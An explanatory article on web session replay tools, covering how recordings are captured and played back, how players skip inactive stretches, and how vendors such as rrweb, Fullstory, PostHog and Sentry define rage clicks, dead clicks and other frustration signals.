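# Inactivity Skipping and Event Markers in Web Session Replay, and Whether They Suit AI Agents

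## What is a web session replay, and how much of one do people watch?

A session replay is a reconstruction of one visit to a website or app that others can play back like a video. The viewer sees roughly what the visitor saw, including the pointer moving, menus opening and text appearing in form fields (or asterisks, if the site masks what people type). Companies use replays to find out why people abandon a purchase or what a customer did just before something broke.

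Most people who use the web have visited sites that carry session recording software. *Exposed* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) matched the browsing of about 1,130 American adults in June 2022 against automated scans of the sites they visited. During that month, 89.7% of them visited a site with session recording at least once, and 76% did so at least ten times, although such sites made up only about 3% of the average person's visits. A site can carry a recording script but record only a sample of its visitors, so the share of visits that became replays is probably lower.

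### From page to recording and back

To record sessions, a site's owner adds a script called the recorder to the site's pages. When the recorder starts, it copies the page's DOM (Document Object Model), the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, including headings, images, buttons, and form fields, and how they nest inside one another. After this snapshot, it stores only what happens next, as a stream of small timestamped entries. Some entries describe changes to the page, such as a new element or altered text. Others describe input events, which are the visitor's clicks, scrolls, key presses, and pointer movements. Grafana Labs' *How Session Replay works* also lists text selection, window resizing, and entries that mark where the recording paused and resumed.

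Suppose a shopper tries a discount code. The stream records this without any pictures. The snapshot holds the checkout page. An entry at 4.2 seconds records a click on the code field, and the entries after it record the text that appears there. At 9.8 seconds the shopper clicks "Apply", and at 10.3 seconds the page changes to show a line of red text under the field with the message that the code is not valid.

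The recording is light enough to collect from ordinary visitors without their noticing. Fullstory, one of the best-known vendors, uses a script of about 60 kilobytes that queues events in the browser and sends them in compressed bundles every five seconds. Datadog's *Session Replay* puts the recorder's expected network traffic at less than 100 kilobytes a minute.

The player, the viewer's side of the software, turns the stream back into a moving page. *How does session replay work Part3*, by rrweb's maintainer, yz-yu, describes how this works in rrweb, an open-source library. The player first rebuilds the whole page from the snapshot, then applies each later entry at its recorded moment. The browser's standard timer fires late whenever the browser is busy, so rrweb runs its own timer and keeps recalibrating it, usually to within one frame. The same timer makes fast-forward possible. If the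 viewer drags the slider to minute 12, the player applies every earlier entry in one burst and continues at normal pace.

Each entry depends on the ones before it, so a recorder can't keep just the last moments before a crash by deleting everything earlier. It has to take a new full snapshot periodically and discard only what came before a snapshot. With a new snapshot every 200 events, rrweb can provide the last 200 to 400 events before an error, but not an exact number.

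Microsoft's *Recordings overview* describes web replays as step-by-step reconstructions, and PostHog's *Session Replay 101* tells customers that they are not videos. A replay may therefore not match what the visitor saw. Grafana Labs' recorder leaves out the contents of canvas elements (areas that a page paints directly, as many maps and games do) and of frames from another domain, unless the site turns on recording for them. Recordings often store only an image's address, so the player has to fetch the image again or the vendor has to keep a copy. A script cannot trigger the browser's own hover state, so rrweb's player imitates the highlight on a button under the pointer by adding a substitute style to the element. A replay is good evidence of what was on the page and what the visitor did there, but weaker evidence of exactly what the screen looked like.

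The advantage of a DOM recording is that a program can search it. A screencast stores the pixels that the browser rendered, so finding the click on "Apply" takes a person or image recognition. A DOM recording stores that click as an entry with a type, a target and a time. A program can list every click, measure the time between two of them, or check whether the page changed afterwards, without drawing any frames. Most of the methods that players use to shorten a recording rely on this.

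### Where a session begins and ends

A recording normally covers one session. Because visitors do not sign off, nearly all products use a timeout to decide when the session has ended. Fullstory ends a session after 30 minutes of inactivity across all of the visitor's open pages, or after 24 hours of active capture. A visitor who leaves a page open, steps away for 40 minutes and then returns therefore starts a second session on the same page. Microsoft Clarity also uses a 30-minute timeout, while Datadog ends a session after 15 minutes of inactivity and caps it at four hours.

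*User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time* (Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues, 2014) traces the half-hour cut-off to a 1995 paper by Catledge and Pitkow, who found a mean of 9.3 minutes between logged events and added one and a half standard deviations to get 25.5 minutes. Later researchers rounded this up to 30. To find a better-founded number, Halfaker and colleagues collected the gaps between each user's successive actions on Wikipedia, AOL's search engine, Stack Overflow and several other services, and plotted them on a logarithmic scale. In most cases the gaps formed two humps, one at around a minute and the other at around a day. A natural cut-off is the point where a gap is equally likely to belong to either hump.

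Using that method, they recommend about one hour as a rule of thumb, but the individual results vary widely: 29 minutes for readers in Wikipedia's mobile app, 46 for readers of its desktop site, 115 for AOL searches, and 335 for people asking questions on Stack Overflow. Thirty minutes is a defensible convention, but on some kinds of site it will split one piece of work into two sessions.

The more important effect for replay is that a 30-minute timeout allows a session to contain one or more 29-minute gaps. A visitor who browses for two minutes, takes a 25-minute phone call and then browses for three more minutes leaves a single 30-minute recording with only five minutes of activity.

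### The products and the people who use them

The session replay tools mentioned most often are Fullstory, Hotjar, LogRocket, Microsoft Clarity and PostHog. The analytics company Contentsquare bought Hotjar in 2021 and ran it independently for some years. On August 26, 2026, it began notifying Hotjar customers that their accounts would move to Contentsquare's own platform unless they opted out.

These vendors aim replay mostly at product teams and designers. Microsoft suggests that they use recordings to see where visitors get frustrated, or whether people miss a button because they never scroll down to it. A second audience, engineers, came to replay through software monitoring. Datadog, New Relic, Sentry, Splunk and Grafana Labs all sell tools that tell engineers when an application is slow or failing, and a replay shows them what the failure looked like to the user. Grafana Labs added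 replay only recently, and *Visual playback of the user journey* (2026) presents it to engineering teams as an addition to their metrics and logs. Splunk also recommends replay to a third audience, support staff, who can see an error from the customer's side and ask fewer questions about what the customer clicked.

Different brands of session replay often use the same engine, rrweb. Its website lists 18 organisations that use it, including PostHog, Sentry, Datadog, Mixpanel, Amplitude, New Relic and Pendo. A few of the 18 use it for something other than replay (HowdyGo makes interactive product demos). The list is probably incomplete, because Grafana Labs is not on it even though its recorder's options, such as "recordCanvas" and "collectFonts", have the same names as rrweb's. Fullstory, Hotjar, LogRocket and Clarity are also missing. Fullstory loads its own capture script, and Clarity runs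 on a separate open-source recorder and player, which Microsoft publishes as *Clarity*.

Vendors that build on rrweb start with the same way of recording a page and the same basic player, including its settings for inactive time. Each company has to write its own tools to help customers choose among recordings because, as Mixpanel points out, rrweb does not sort or filter replays or work out which user events they correspond to.

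### How much of it anyone watches

The best figures on viewing come from a vendor, PostHog, whose *Nobody watches their session replays* covers all the company's customers over the 90 days to about August 12, 2026. They captured roughly 2.5 billion web recordings and opened about 4.2 million, or about one in 600. The count excludes half a billion mobile recordings and some 52 million recordings of zero length, so empty files do not inflate the unopened share.

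People who open a recording also usually watch only a small part of it. PostHog timed 7.65 million viewing sessions, a little under two per opened recording. The median viewing lasted 17 seconds, and two-thirds ended within 30 seconds. The recordings averaged 28 minutes, with a median of about five minutes. By these figures, a typical viewer sees 1% of a recording of average length, or about 6% of one of median length.

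A few very long recordings could explain the gap between the two averages, though PostHog does not break the lengths down. According to an older copy of its documentation, PostHog ends a session after 30 minutes without activity and lets it run for up to 24 hours. One 24-hour recording and sixty five-minute recordings would have a median length of five minutes and a mean of 28.5. In a mix like this, most recordings are short, and a few long sessions, quite possibly with long inactive stretches, supply much of the running time.

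The size of the backlog also depends on which average is used. PostHog's median customer captured around 340 recordings in the quarter, which the company converts into 28 hours of footage by counting five minutes for each. But a total depends on the mean, and if that customer's recordings average 28 minutes, the total is nearly 160 hours. Even the lower figure would take three and a half working days to watch, and few people try. Among the roughly 128,000 people who watched any replays, the median viewer opened 12 in three months, and only the top 1% opened more than about 800. One person opened 24,649, or around 270 a day.

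The 17-second figure can understate how much of a recording people watch, because it measures viewing time and the player may be running fast. Among people who change the playback speed, nearly one in five goes straight to 8× or 16×. At 8×, 17 seconds of viewing covers more than two minutes of recording. A short viewing can also be enough. An engineer who follows a link from an error report to the moment of the crash may need only ten seconds, and in the data that viewing looks the same as one by somebody who got bored. An unopened recording isn't necessarily a waste either, since part of the reason to record thousands of visits is to have the right one on file when a complaint arrives.

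PostHog has a commercial interest in reporting that few recordings get watched. Its article leads up to an advertisement for Replay Vision, an AI tool that watches recordings automatically, which had gone on sale three weeks earlier. That is a reason to discount the article's tone ("chat, are we cooked?") more than its counts, which are defined in a footnote and reflect badly on PostHog's older product. Other vendors also suggest that most recordings go unwatched, though their evidence is less precise. Hotjar's *See where users rage click with session recording software*, an undated marketing page, reports 1.7 billion sessions tracked a year and 27 million recordings watched. If those numbers are comparable, about 1.6% of sessions were watched, nearly ten times PostHog's share. In *Replay Insights*, Swenson (2026) of Amplitude, another analytics company, told customers that finding the replays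 worth watching among millions "takes too much effort", though he was also announcing an AI product to do it for them.

Even allowing generously for all this, people watch hardly any of the recorded time. What they do see depends heavily on the replay software, which guides viewers in three main ways. It skips stretches in which the visitor seems to be doing nothing, marks clicks, errors and signs of frustration on the timeline, and ranks sessions so that those that seem to matter come first.

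## How does a player decide that a stretch is idle, and what does it do with it?

A player infers that a visitor is idle from gaps between the timestamped entries in a recording. Its rule must define which entries count as activity and how long a gap has to last. Vendors set these differently, and several publish only part of their rule. rrweb is the easiest to examine because its code is open.

### Skipping in rrweb

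Socket's *Comparing version 0.7.9 to 0.7.10* reproduces the code of an early rrweb release. (Socket is a security company that shows what changed between versions of open-source packages.) When skip inactivity is on, the player in that release works like this:

1. It applies the next entry in the recording, such as a click or a change to the page.
2. It searches the later entries for the next input event.
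3. It measures the recorded time between the entry it has just applied and that input event. If the gap is longer than ten seconds multiplied by the current playback speed, it starts to skip.
4. It sets the skipping speed by dividing the gap in seconds by five and rounding to a whole number, up to a maximum of 360×.
5. It plays everything in the gap at that speed. On reaching the input event, it returns to the speed the viewer had chosen.

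Because of the division by five, nearly every idle stretch takes about five seconds to watch. A one-minute gap plays at 12× and a ten-minute gap at 120×, and both last five seconds. Rounding makes the playback time of short gaps vary slightly. An 11-second gap, for example, plays at 2× and takes 5.5 seconds, so skipping it saves only 5.5 seconds. The speed reaches its cap of 360× for a 30-minute gap, which is also how long Fullstory and Clarity wait before ending an inactive session. Any longer gap takes proportionally longer to play.

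The player multiplies the threshold by the playback speed. At normal speed a gap has to exceed ten seconds, but at 4× it has to exceed 40, because the viewer would watch 40 recorded seconds in ten. Both constants therefore concern the viewer's time. The viewer waits at most ten seconds through a gap the player leaves alone, and roughly five through one it shortens. Neither constant is an estimate of how long a visitor can go without touching the page before they have stopped paying attention.

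The player handles the start and end of a recording differently from the middle. It can skip only to a later input event, so if the visitor never interacts with the page again, it plays the remainder at normal speed. At the start, the player searches for the next input event only after applying a change or an input event, and the opening snapshot is neither. If a visitor opens a completely static page and reads it for a minute before moving the mouse, that minute plays in full.

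This release is old, and the rule may have changed since. rrweb's release notes for version 2.0.0 list well over a hundred changes, but none concerns inactivity skipping, so the basic procedure is probably the same. A company that builds its product on rrweb can still replace it.

### Which entries count as input

rrweb numbers the kinds of entry it records. In the early release, changes to the DOM are number 0, and the numbers from 1 to 5 stand for pointer movement, mouse and touch actions, scrolling, window resizing, and changes to form fields. The skipping rule accepts 1 to 5 and ignores 0. A page can therefore load new results, show an error or replace its entire contents during a gap without the player slowing down.

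The mouse and touch group includes pressing and releasing a button, single and double clicks, right-clicks, the start and end of a touch, and a form field gaining or losing focus. Pointer movement counts too, and the recorder samples it as often as every 50 milliseconds, so a visitor who nudges the mouse every nine seconds never becomes idle. Typing counts through its effect on a form field, so someone pressing keys in a browser game, where no field changes, could look idle while playing.

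In rrweb's early release, touch movement belonged to the mouse and touch group, so it counted as input. Later versions give it a separate number, 6. Playing or pausing a video, dragging and selecting text also have numbers above 5. If the player still accepts only 1 to 5 as input, none of these counts by itself. That rarely matters for touch, since a swipe normally begins with a touch that does count and usually scrolls the page. It matters more for video, because the click on the play button counts as input, but the player treats the three minutes the visitor then spends watching as idle.

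The rule can also count an idle stretch as active, because the page itself can produce some entries in the accepted range. rrweb's recorder logs a change to a form field even when a script made it. If a currency converter rewrites the total in a field every few seconds, the recording fills with "input" even if the visitor has left. A banner that scrolls sideways by itself can also register as activity. Version 2.0.0 of rrweb has an optional setting that labels whether the visitor or a script changed a field, but nothing in the release notes connects that label to skipping.

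### A six-minute example

In this invented session with round numbers, a shopper fills in a checkout form, stops to read the returns policy, enters card details, hesitates and presses "Pay". The page shows a static message that the payment is processing. Two minutes later, a red notice that the bank declined the card appears for ten seconds. The shopper, who was looking for another card, comes back a little under two minutes after the notice disappears and tries again.

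| Recorded time | What happens | Length | Time to watch in rrweb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:20 | Shopper enters an address | 20 s | 20 s |
| 0:20–1:20 | No input; shopper reads the returns policy | 60 s | 5 s |
| 1:20–1:35 | Shopper enters card details | 15 s | 15 s |
| 1:35–1:43 | No input; shopper hesitates | 8 s | 8 s |
| 1:43–1:50 | Shopper ticks a box and presses "Pay" | 7 s | 7 s |
| 1:50–5:50 | No input; notice appears from 3:50 to 4:00 | 240 s | 5 s |
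| 5:50–6:00 | Shopper returns and presses "Pay" again | 10 s | 10 s |
| Total | | 360 s | 70 s |

Under the early rrweb rule, a viewer gets through the six minutes in 70 seconds and sees every action at its natural pace. But the long gap plays at 48×, so the notice stays on screen for about 0.2 seconds. A viewer might notice a flash of red but could not read the sentence. Without that sentence, the shopper seems to have pressed "Pay" twice for no reason.

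Skipping also begins as soon as the player applies the last input event before a long pause, so it speeds up the page's reaction to that event along with the pause. If the "Pay" button turned grey for four seconds after the click, the viewer would see that for less than a tenth of a second. The page's reaction to a click is often what an engineer opened the replay to see.

At very high speeds, some things may never appear. The player advances its clock once per screen refresh and applies all the entries that are due in one batch. On a display that refreshes 60 times a second, playback at 48× moves the recording forward by 0.8 seconds per refresh, so anything that came and went within 0.8 seconds might never be drawn. The clock can also overshoot the end of the gap by up to 0.8 seconds, in which case the player applies the first moments of the visitor's return all at once. At the 360× maximum,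 each refresh covers six seconds, so after a half-hour absence, the visitor's first six seconds back could pass in a single frame.

Playback speed affects which gaps the player skips. At 8×, the threshold rises to 80 seconds, so the player no longer skips the minute spent on the returns policy, which takes seven and a half seconds to play at that speed. The final gap still plays at 48×, because the skipping speed depends only on the gap's length. The whole session now takes 20 seconds, and the notice is no easier or harder to see.

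If the shopper had never touched the page again after the first click, the player would have had no later input event to skip to. It would have played the wait at normal speed and shown the notice for its full ten seconds, but the viewer would have had to watch a motionless page for two minutes to see it.

### How other vendors define inactivity

Fullstory describes clicks, touches and scrolls as "heuristics of user activity" and marks time without such events as inactive. Grafana Labs' *View session replays* defines inactivity as a stretch with no user action, "for example clicks, scrolling, or typing". Microsoft's *Inline Player* describes Clarity only as skipping periods of inactivity "on the page", which could refer to the visitor, the page or both. None of the three gives a minimum length in seconds.

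LiveSession, a smaller replay vendor, starts counting inactivity once four seconds have passed since the last click, mouse movement, scroll or tap (*How inactivity is calculated?*). rrweb's threshold is ten seconds, and because it looks ahead to see how long a gap will be, it treats all of a long gap as idle. LiveSession treats only the time after the first four seconds as idle, so the four seconds after the click on "Pay" play at normal speed and the greyed-out button stays visible.

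Because its threshold is shorter, LiveSession also marks the second half of the shopper's eight-second hesitation as inactive, though a hesitation just before payment may be one of the more interesting parts of the visit to someone studying a checkout. Across the session, LiveSession would classify 296 of the 360 seconds as inactive, and a viewer who watched only the other 64 would not see the notice.

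The lists of events matter as much as the thresholds. If the shopper followed the returns policy with the mouse pointer while reading, as some people do, rrweb and LiveSession would both treat the minute as active. Fullstory's and Grafana Labs' lists leave out pointer movement, so a player that followed either list exactly would treat the same minute as idle. But both vendors offer their lists as examples, and their actual rules may cover more. LiveSession's definition omits typing, so read strictly, it would classify someone typing a long complaint without touching the mouse as inactive after four seconds. This is more likely an omission in a very short help page than how the product behaves.

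Clarity also logs when a page becomes hidden behind another tab or window and when it becomes visible again, which could improve any of these rules. If the page was hidden during a gap, the visitor was almost certainly not looking at it, but if it was visible, they may have been reading, waiting or away from the screen. Microsoft describes these entries as events that a viewer can inspect, but does not connect them to the skip setting.

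### When changes on the screen count as activity

Citrix's Session Recording records Windows desktops and applications that employees use remotely from a company's servers, rather than web pages, so it has no DOM to work with. According to *Highlight idle periods*, the software records an idle event after more than 30 seconds without user activity, which includes keyboard input, mouse input and changes to the graphics on the screen.

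Screens change constantly in trivial ways, so Citrix sets minimums. Graphics changes count only if at least three packets of graphics data arrive within two seconds, and the software ignores packets smaller than 300 bytes. The first limit probably excludes infrequent changes, such as a clock that updates once a minute, and the second may exclude frequent but small ones, such as a blinking text cursor. Administrators can change all of these values.

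Whether Citrix's rule keeps the bank's notice out of an idle stretch depends on how the server sends it. If the notice's appearance and disappearance each produce enough large packets, the rule splits the four-minute wait into an idle stretch of two minutes, ten non-idle seconds that contain the notice, and another idle stretch of almost two minutes. If a small notice arrives in a single packet, the whole wait counts as idle, including the notice, as in the web players.

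| Rule | 60 s reading | 8 s hesitation | 240 s wait | Ten-second notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socket's copy of early rrweb | Idle | Active | Idle | Inside the idle stretch |
| LiveSession | Idle after 4 s | Idle after 4 s | Idle after 4 s | Inside the idle stretch |
| Citrix | Idle | Active | Idle, or split in two by the notice | Active if the changes are large enough |
| Fullstory, Grafana Labs | Idle if the threshold is under 60 s | Depends on the threshold | Idle if the threshold is under 240 s | Inside the idle stretch |

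Counting screen changes as activity can make an idle stretch look active. Suppose the payment page had shown an animated spinner instead of a static message. The animation could easily produce three sizeable packets every two seconds, and the whole four minutes would then count as active under Citrix's rule. The player would keep the notice, but the viewer would have to find it in four minutes of spinner. Many web pages have the same problem, with countdowns, rotating advertisements and chat windows that open by themselves. A web player that treated every DOM change as activity would hardly ever find an idle stretch on such a page, which may be why rrweb doesn't count DOM changes at all.

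Still, a web replay has more information than Citrix for telling a meaningful change from a trivial one. Citrix's rule uses the number and size of graphics packets, which reveal little about their content. A DOM recording contains the text of the notice, the element that held it, and the times it appeared and vanished. The rrweb rule doesn't use this information to determine what to skip, even though the player must process all of those changes to rebuild the page.

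### Jumping, fast-forwarding and shrinking

Once a player classifies a stretch as idle, it can fast-forward through it, leave it out, or shrink it on the progress bar. Product labels do not reliably distinguish these. The "Skip inactivity" button in Grafana Labs' player fast-forwards. Microsoft writes that Clarity skips inactive periods, which might mean that it fast-forwards through them or leaves them out.

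Fast-forwarding, as in rrweb, keeps the idle stretch in view. The viewer can see that time is passing and may notice a large change, which gives them a reason to rewind. rrweb's player also sends a signal when it starts and stops skipping, so the surrounding interface can show the viewer what is happening. Without that explanation, people who don't know about the setting can mistake it for a fault. Propel Commerce's help page *Why is the replayer fast forwarding or skipping parts of the replay?* addresses this confusion. In that company's player, the setting is on by default, and playback returns to normal speed when the shopper next moves.

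A jump hides the idle stretch, but the player still applies every change in it before showing the page on the other side, so lasting changes are still visible afterward. The viewer would see the bank's notice after the jump if it had stayed on the page until the shopper came back, but would get no sign of a notice that disappeared during the gap. Jumps therefore do little harm when someone is studying a page that changes only when the visitor acts, but they can badly mislead the viewer about a page that shows brief messages.

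Whether the player speeds through an idle stretch or jumps over it matters less for very short events. At 48×, a viewer is about as likely to miss a half-second message as if the player had jumped over it.

Shrinking the long gaps leaves more of the progress bar for the rest of the session. Suppose the bar for the six-minute session is 1,000 pixels wide. On an ordinary bar, the two long gaps take up 833 pixels, and everything else, including all the shopper's actions, gets the remaining 167, so the click on "Pay" is a small target. If the player shrinks each long gap to ten pixels, the rest of the session gets 980, and the click is much easier to find.

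Amplitude made this change in July 2024, condensing inactive periods on its progress bar "to a minimum" because long sessions tended to contain extremely long gaps that made a replay very hard to interact with. The condensed bar makes it easier to find the visitor's actions but harder to find something the page did by itself. The ten-second notice takes up 28 pixels of the ordinary bar, enough to hit with a mouse, but less than half a pixel of the condensed one.

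Some players keep the timeline's proportions and colour the idle stretches. rrweb's standard player paints them light grey by default, and developers can change the shade. In Crazy Egg's *Recordings Controls*, the grey portions are pauses that a viewer can choose to skip. Citrix highlights idle periods only in its web player. Its other player does not show them because Citrix stores idle events in a database, separately from the recording files. Colouring keeps the timeline accurate, so a viewer can see, for example, that four minutes passed between two clicks and decide whether to watch them.

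All of these treatments are reversible, since the entries are still in the recording and the viewer can turn the setting off. The default still affects what viewers see. Skipping was off by default in the early rrweb library, while Amplitude's "Hide Inactivity" setting is on for new users. Before May 2026, Amplitude viewers who wanted to see the gaps had to turn the setting off each time they opened a replay. Amplitude now saves their choice, but viewers who have never changed the setting still see sessions with the gaps hidden.

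Idle time can also be missing because the recorder never captured it, and no player setting can restore it. Acoustic's *Inactivity timeout setting* describes a recorder that stops recording a page after a set period without user interaction. Otherwise, late messages from a forgotten tab could create stray sessions containing a single entry or accidentally keep an application's login alive. Acoustic advises customers to set this limit below the session timeout. With a one-minute limit, the recording of the checkout would have ended a minute before the bank's notice appeared, so the replay would not include the notice.

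## What do the marks on the timeline stand for, and how are signs of frustration detected?

An event marker is an icon or coloured mark on the timeline that shows when something happened, so a viewer can go straight to it. Markers can help viewers who skip idle stretches find the important moments in the rest of the recording, and can also warn them that something happened during a skipped stretch.

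Markers on the timeline show ordinary actions such as clicks and page changes, technical faults such as script errors and slow responses, or frustration signals. A frustration signal is a pattern that a vendor treats as a sign of trouble, such as several fast clicks on the same spot. The recorder's log already contains the ordinary actions and most faults, but each vendor infers frustration signals from the log using its own rules.

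### Plain events and technical faults

Hotjar puts an icon on the timeline when the visitor opens a page or a tab, clicks, enters text, resizes the window or answers a survey. It also marks custom events that the site's developers define, such as a completed purchase. Rage clicks and U-turns get small icons in the same row, and hovering over an icon shows its name.

According to Fullstory's *What do the symbols represent in Session Replay?*, markers appear in two places. The bar under the recording shows activity, inactivity, page changes and custom events. A list on the right gives the details, including clicks, form entries, errors, loading times and frustration signals. If the viewer found the session through a search, the matching events appear in pink. This helps in a busy session, where a visitor may click hundreds of times and a click icon shows only that the visitor was active.

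New Relic added fault markers to its timeline in June 2025. *Enhanced session replay player* (New Relic, 2025) describes a red marker for JavaScript errors and an orange one for problems with Largest Contentful Paint, the time a page takes to display its largest element. A separate icon marks problems with Interaction to Next Paint, the delay between a visitor's input and the next change on the screen. If several problems share a timestamp, the player combines them into one marker with a number on it.

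Failed requests are another common fault. When a page requests something from a server, the reply includes a status code. OpenReplay, another replay vendor, marks replies whose codes are in the 400s, which mean the server rejected the request, and images that fail to load. Grafana Labs gives the example of a bank customer who tries to send $12,000 and gets only a vague error message. Orange markers on the timeline show the viewer where the requests failed, with code 422.

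A marker like this could have kept viewers from missing the bank's ten-second notice in the checkout example. If the server had returned an error code for the declined card, the player could have put a marker at about 3:50, inside the idle stretch. But servers can also report a declined card in a successful response, and then there is no failed request to mark.

LogRocket's *Signals* describes a marker for that case, the "error state". The site's staff specify an element, such as the box that holds payment errors, and LogRocket records an event whenever that element becomes visible. LogRocket also offers default definitions for common error phrases. A definition applies only after someone creates it, so it doesn't mark the notice in older recordings.

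A fault marker doesn't mean the visitor noticed anything. Some script errors stop a purchase, while others have no visible effect, and a failed request may affect only the site's own statistics. A timeline without fault markers doesn't prove that nothing went wrong either, because LogRocket processes only a sample of network traffic.

### Where the rage click came from

Fullstory devised and named the rage click. Its undated launch post, *Using Rage Clicks, Error Clicks, and Dead Clicks*, begins with what it calls perhaps the most-asked question in the company's history: "How do I know which sessions to watch?" Before the launch, customers had to guess what might have annoyed their visitors and search for it.

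The exact date is uncertain. *Explaining rage click*, from the marketing news site PPC Land, reports that Fullstory dates its tracking to 2015, but that its trademark application of July 2017 gives February 2017 as the first commercial use. Both could be right if Fullstory was counting these clicks before it sold anything under the name. By August 2017 Fullstory also had a benchmark called Rage Grade, which compared a site's level of frustration with that of similar companies. It appears in hunted.space's list of that month's launches on the website Product Hunt.

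Other vendors later adopted the idea. Microsoft Clarity had rage clicks when it launched publicly in October 2020, and Datadog added them in June 2022 and Sentry in August 2023. Mixpanel followed in November 2025 with *Session Replay Frustration Signals* (2025).

### How many clicks make a rage click?

A rule for rage clicks needs a number of clicks, a time window and a definition of "the same spot". The script on the page usually counts the clicks during the visit. Fullstory's *Rage Click* shows developers how to use this to respond immediately, so a site could open a help window for a visitor who is repeatedly clicking a button.

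The rule in Hotjar's *Use Cases for Filtering Recordings* requires the fastest clicking, with five clicks on the same element within 500 milliseconds. That leaves an average of at most 125 milliseconds between clicks, close to the fastest most people can manage. Datadog's *Frustration Signals* requires more than three clicks on an element within any one-second period.

PostHog's *Autocapture* counts three clicks as a sign of frustration if each is within one second and 30 pixels of the previous one. The three clicks can therefore span up to two seconds and 60 pixels. Customers can change the number of clicks, the time limit and the distance limit.

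Smaller vendors use other values. Sprig's *Frustration Signals* gives a threshold of four clicks in a 60-pixel area over two seconds. By default, the monitoring tool Highlight looks for at least five clicks within a radius of eight pixels over two seconds or longer, according to its help page *Rage Clicks*.

Sentry's rule differs because it also checks whether the page responded. According to *Rage Click Issues*, Sentry records a rage click when a visitor clicks a button, input field or link three or more times within seven seconds without any DOM change or scrolling in that time. The clicks can be two or three seconds apart, which is slower than Hotjar's rule allows. PPC Land reports that Sentry required five clicks when it launched the feature.

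Fullstory, LogRocket and Microsoft do not publish numeric thresholds for rage clicks. Fullstory's *Rage Clicks, Error Clicks, Dead Clicks, and Thrashed Cursor* describes them as clicking or tapping "multiple times, rapidly, in the same area", and PPC Land reports that Fullstory's support staff have told users the precise rule is proprietary. Microsoft's *Semantic metrics* refers to several clicks "in a clustered area in rapid succession".

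The table lists these rules with the vendors' other frustration signals. A dead click is a click that gets no response, and an error click comes just before a script error. A U-turn, which Microsoft calls a quick back, is a fast return to the previous page.

| Product | Rage click | Dead click | Other signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fullstory | Rapid clicks in the same area; numbers not published | No change on the page "within a few seconds" | Error click, thrashed cursor; numbers not published |
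| Hotjar | 5 clicks on one element within 0.5 s | Not among its timeline events | U-turn: return to the previous URL within 7 s |
| LogRocket | Rapid clicks on one element; numbers not published | No response within "a short window" | Frustrating network request; numbers not published |
| Microsoft Clarity | Rapid clicks in a clustered area; numbers not published | No feedback "in a reasonable amount of time" | Click error, quick back, excessive scrolling; numbers not published |
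| PostHog | 3 clicks, each within 1 s and 30 px of the last | No change to the page; time not given | None listed |
| Sentry | 3 or more clicks on one unresponsive element within 7 s | No DOM change or scroll within 7 s | None listed |
| Datadog | More than 3 clicks on one element within 1 s | No action on the page; time not given | Error click; time not given |

### Two shoppers under the same rules

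Suppose a shopper clicks an "Apply" button that does nothing because its script failed to load. The pointer hardly moves between clicks.

| Click | Time | Gap since previous click | Clicks in the past second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 s | – | 1 |
| 2 | 12.6 s | 0.6 s | 2 |
| 3 | 13.3 s | 0.7 s | 2 |
| 4 | 14.1 s | 0.8 s | 2 |

PostHog's rule flags a rage click at 13.3 seconds, because the second and third clicks each come less than a second after the previous one. Datadog's rule doesn't flag one, because no one-second window contains more than two clicks. Sentry's rule flags the shopper's clicks if the page stays unchanged for the full seven seconds. Hotjar's rule doesn't flag them. Sprig's doesn't either, because the four clicks take 2.1 seconds, a tenth of a second over its limit.

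A second shopper wants five tins of paint and clicks the "+" button at 20.0, 20.3, 20.6 and 20.9 seconds. The total on the page goes up each time. Datadog's rule flags this as a rage click, because four clicks fall within one second. Sentry's does not, because the page responded. The clicks also meet PostHog's limits on time and distance, but its newest default settings exempt "+" buttons.

So for these two visits, Datadog records a rage click for the shopper who has no problem but not for the one who is stuck. It may still record a dead click on the broken button. A site that ran two of these products would get different rage click rates from the same visitors, so one vendor's rate can't be used to predict another's.

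### Dead clicks and error clicks

To detect a dead click, a product has to decide which elements to check, what counts as a response and how long to wait for one. LogRocket publishes the most detail about the first two. It checks only elements that look interactive. These include links, buttons, input fields, anything that changes the pointer to a hand or a magnifying glass, and anything the page's code labels as a control for screen readers. It excludes elements without text. Taken literally, this rule leaves out a button that shows only a dustbin icon.

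Sentry checks only buttons, input fields and links. Fullstory seems to check much more, because its examples include an image that looks as if it should zoom in and text that people mistake for a link. Datadog also gives the example of text formatted to look like a link.

Datadog and Mixpanel define dead clicks in nearly opposite ways. Datadog defines them as clicks on a "static element", which was never meant to respond, while Mixpanel defines them as clicks on an "interactive element" that should have responded but did not. A designer usually needs to fix the first problem, and an engineer the second. The products may differ less in practice than these one-line definitions suggest.

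LogRocket counts any of the following as a response to a click: a change to the DOM or the page's styling, scrolling, navigation, a dialog opening, or the visitor typing or moving to a form field. Its description doesn't require the click to have caused the change. If an advertisement rotates just after a visitor clicks a broken button, the rule could count that as the button's response. Changes that a page makes by itself also cause this problem for rules about idle time.

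The waiting time matters on slow pages. Sprig waits 3.5 seconds for a response and Sentry waits seven, so a button that takes five seconds to respond produces a dead click in Sprig but not in Sentry. A frustrated visitor could click that button ten times without triggering Sentry's rage click rule, because the page responds within seven seconds. The rule would also not flag a visitor who gave up and left after four seconds.

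A page can also respond to a click with an error. In Grafana Labs' banking example, the customer tries the button a few more times and gets the same error message. If the message changes the DOM each time, Sentry's rule treats every click as successful. The other rules require fast clicks, and a person who stops to read the message may click too slowly. The markers for failed requests are a more reliable guide to that session.

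Error clicks are identified by timing alone. Fullstory marks a click or tap that comes right before a JavaScript error or an error message in the browser's console, and Datadog and Microsoft have similar rules. None of the three publishes how soon the error has to follow. If an advertising script fails every few seconds regardless of what the visitor does, many ordinary clicks will come shortly before an error and may be marked as its cause. Fullstory acknowledges in its launch post that a click before an error did not necessarily cause it, and advises customers to watch some of the sessions and read the console log.

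Dead clicks and error clicks are mainly evidence about the page, although they are called frustration signals. A visitor who clicks once on a picture, sees nothing happen and reads on produces a dead click without showing any annoyance. LogRocket's "frustrating network request" is meant to combine evidence about the page with evidence about the visitor. It requires an unusually slow request and some sign of impatience during the wait, but scrolling, clicking or moving the mouse counts as impatience, and many people move the mouse while they wait for a page.

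### Thrashed cursors, U-turns and excessive scrolling

Fullstory's thrashed cursor signal marks erratic or circular mouse movement. The company does not publish the speed, distance or number of turns that triggers it. The movement may mean that the visitor is confused, lost or waiting for a page to load, and Fullstory's *Thrashed cursor* lists a broken mouse as another possible cause. The signal covers only desktop visits because phones have no mouse pointer.

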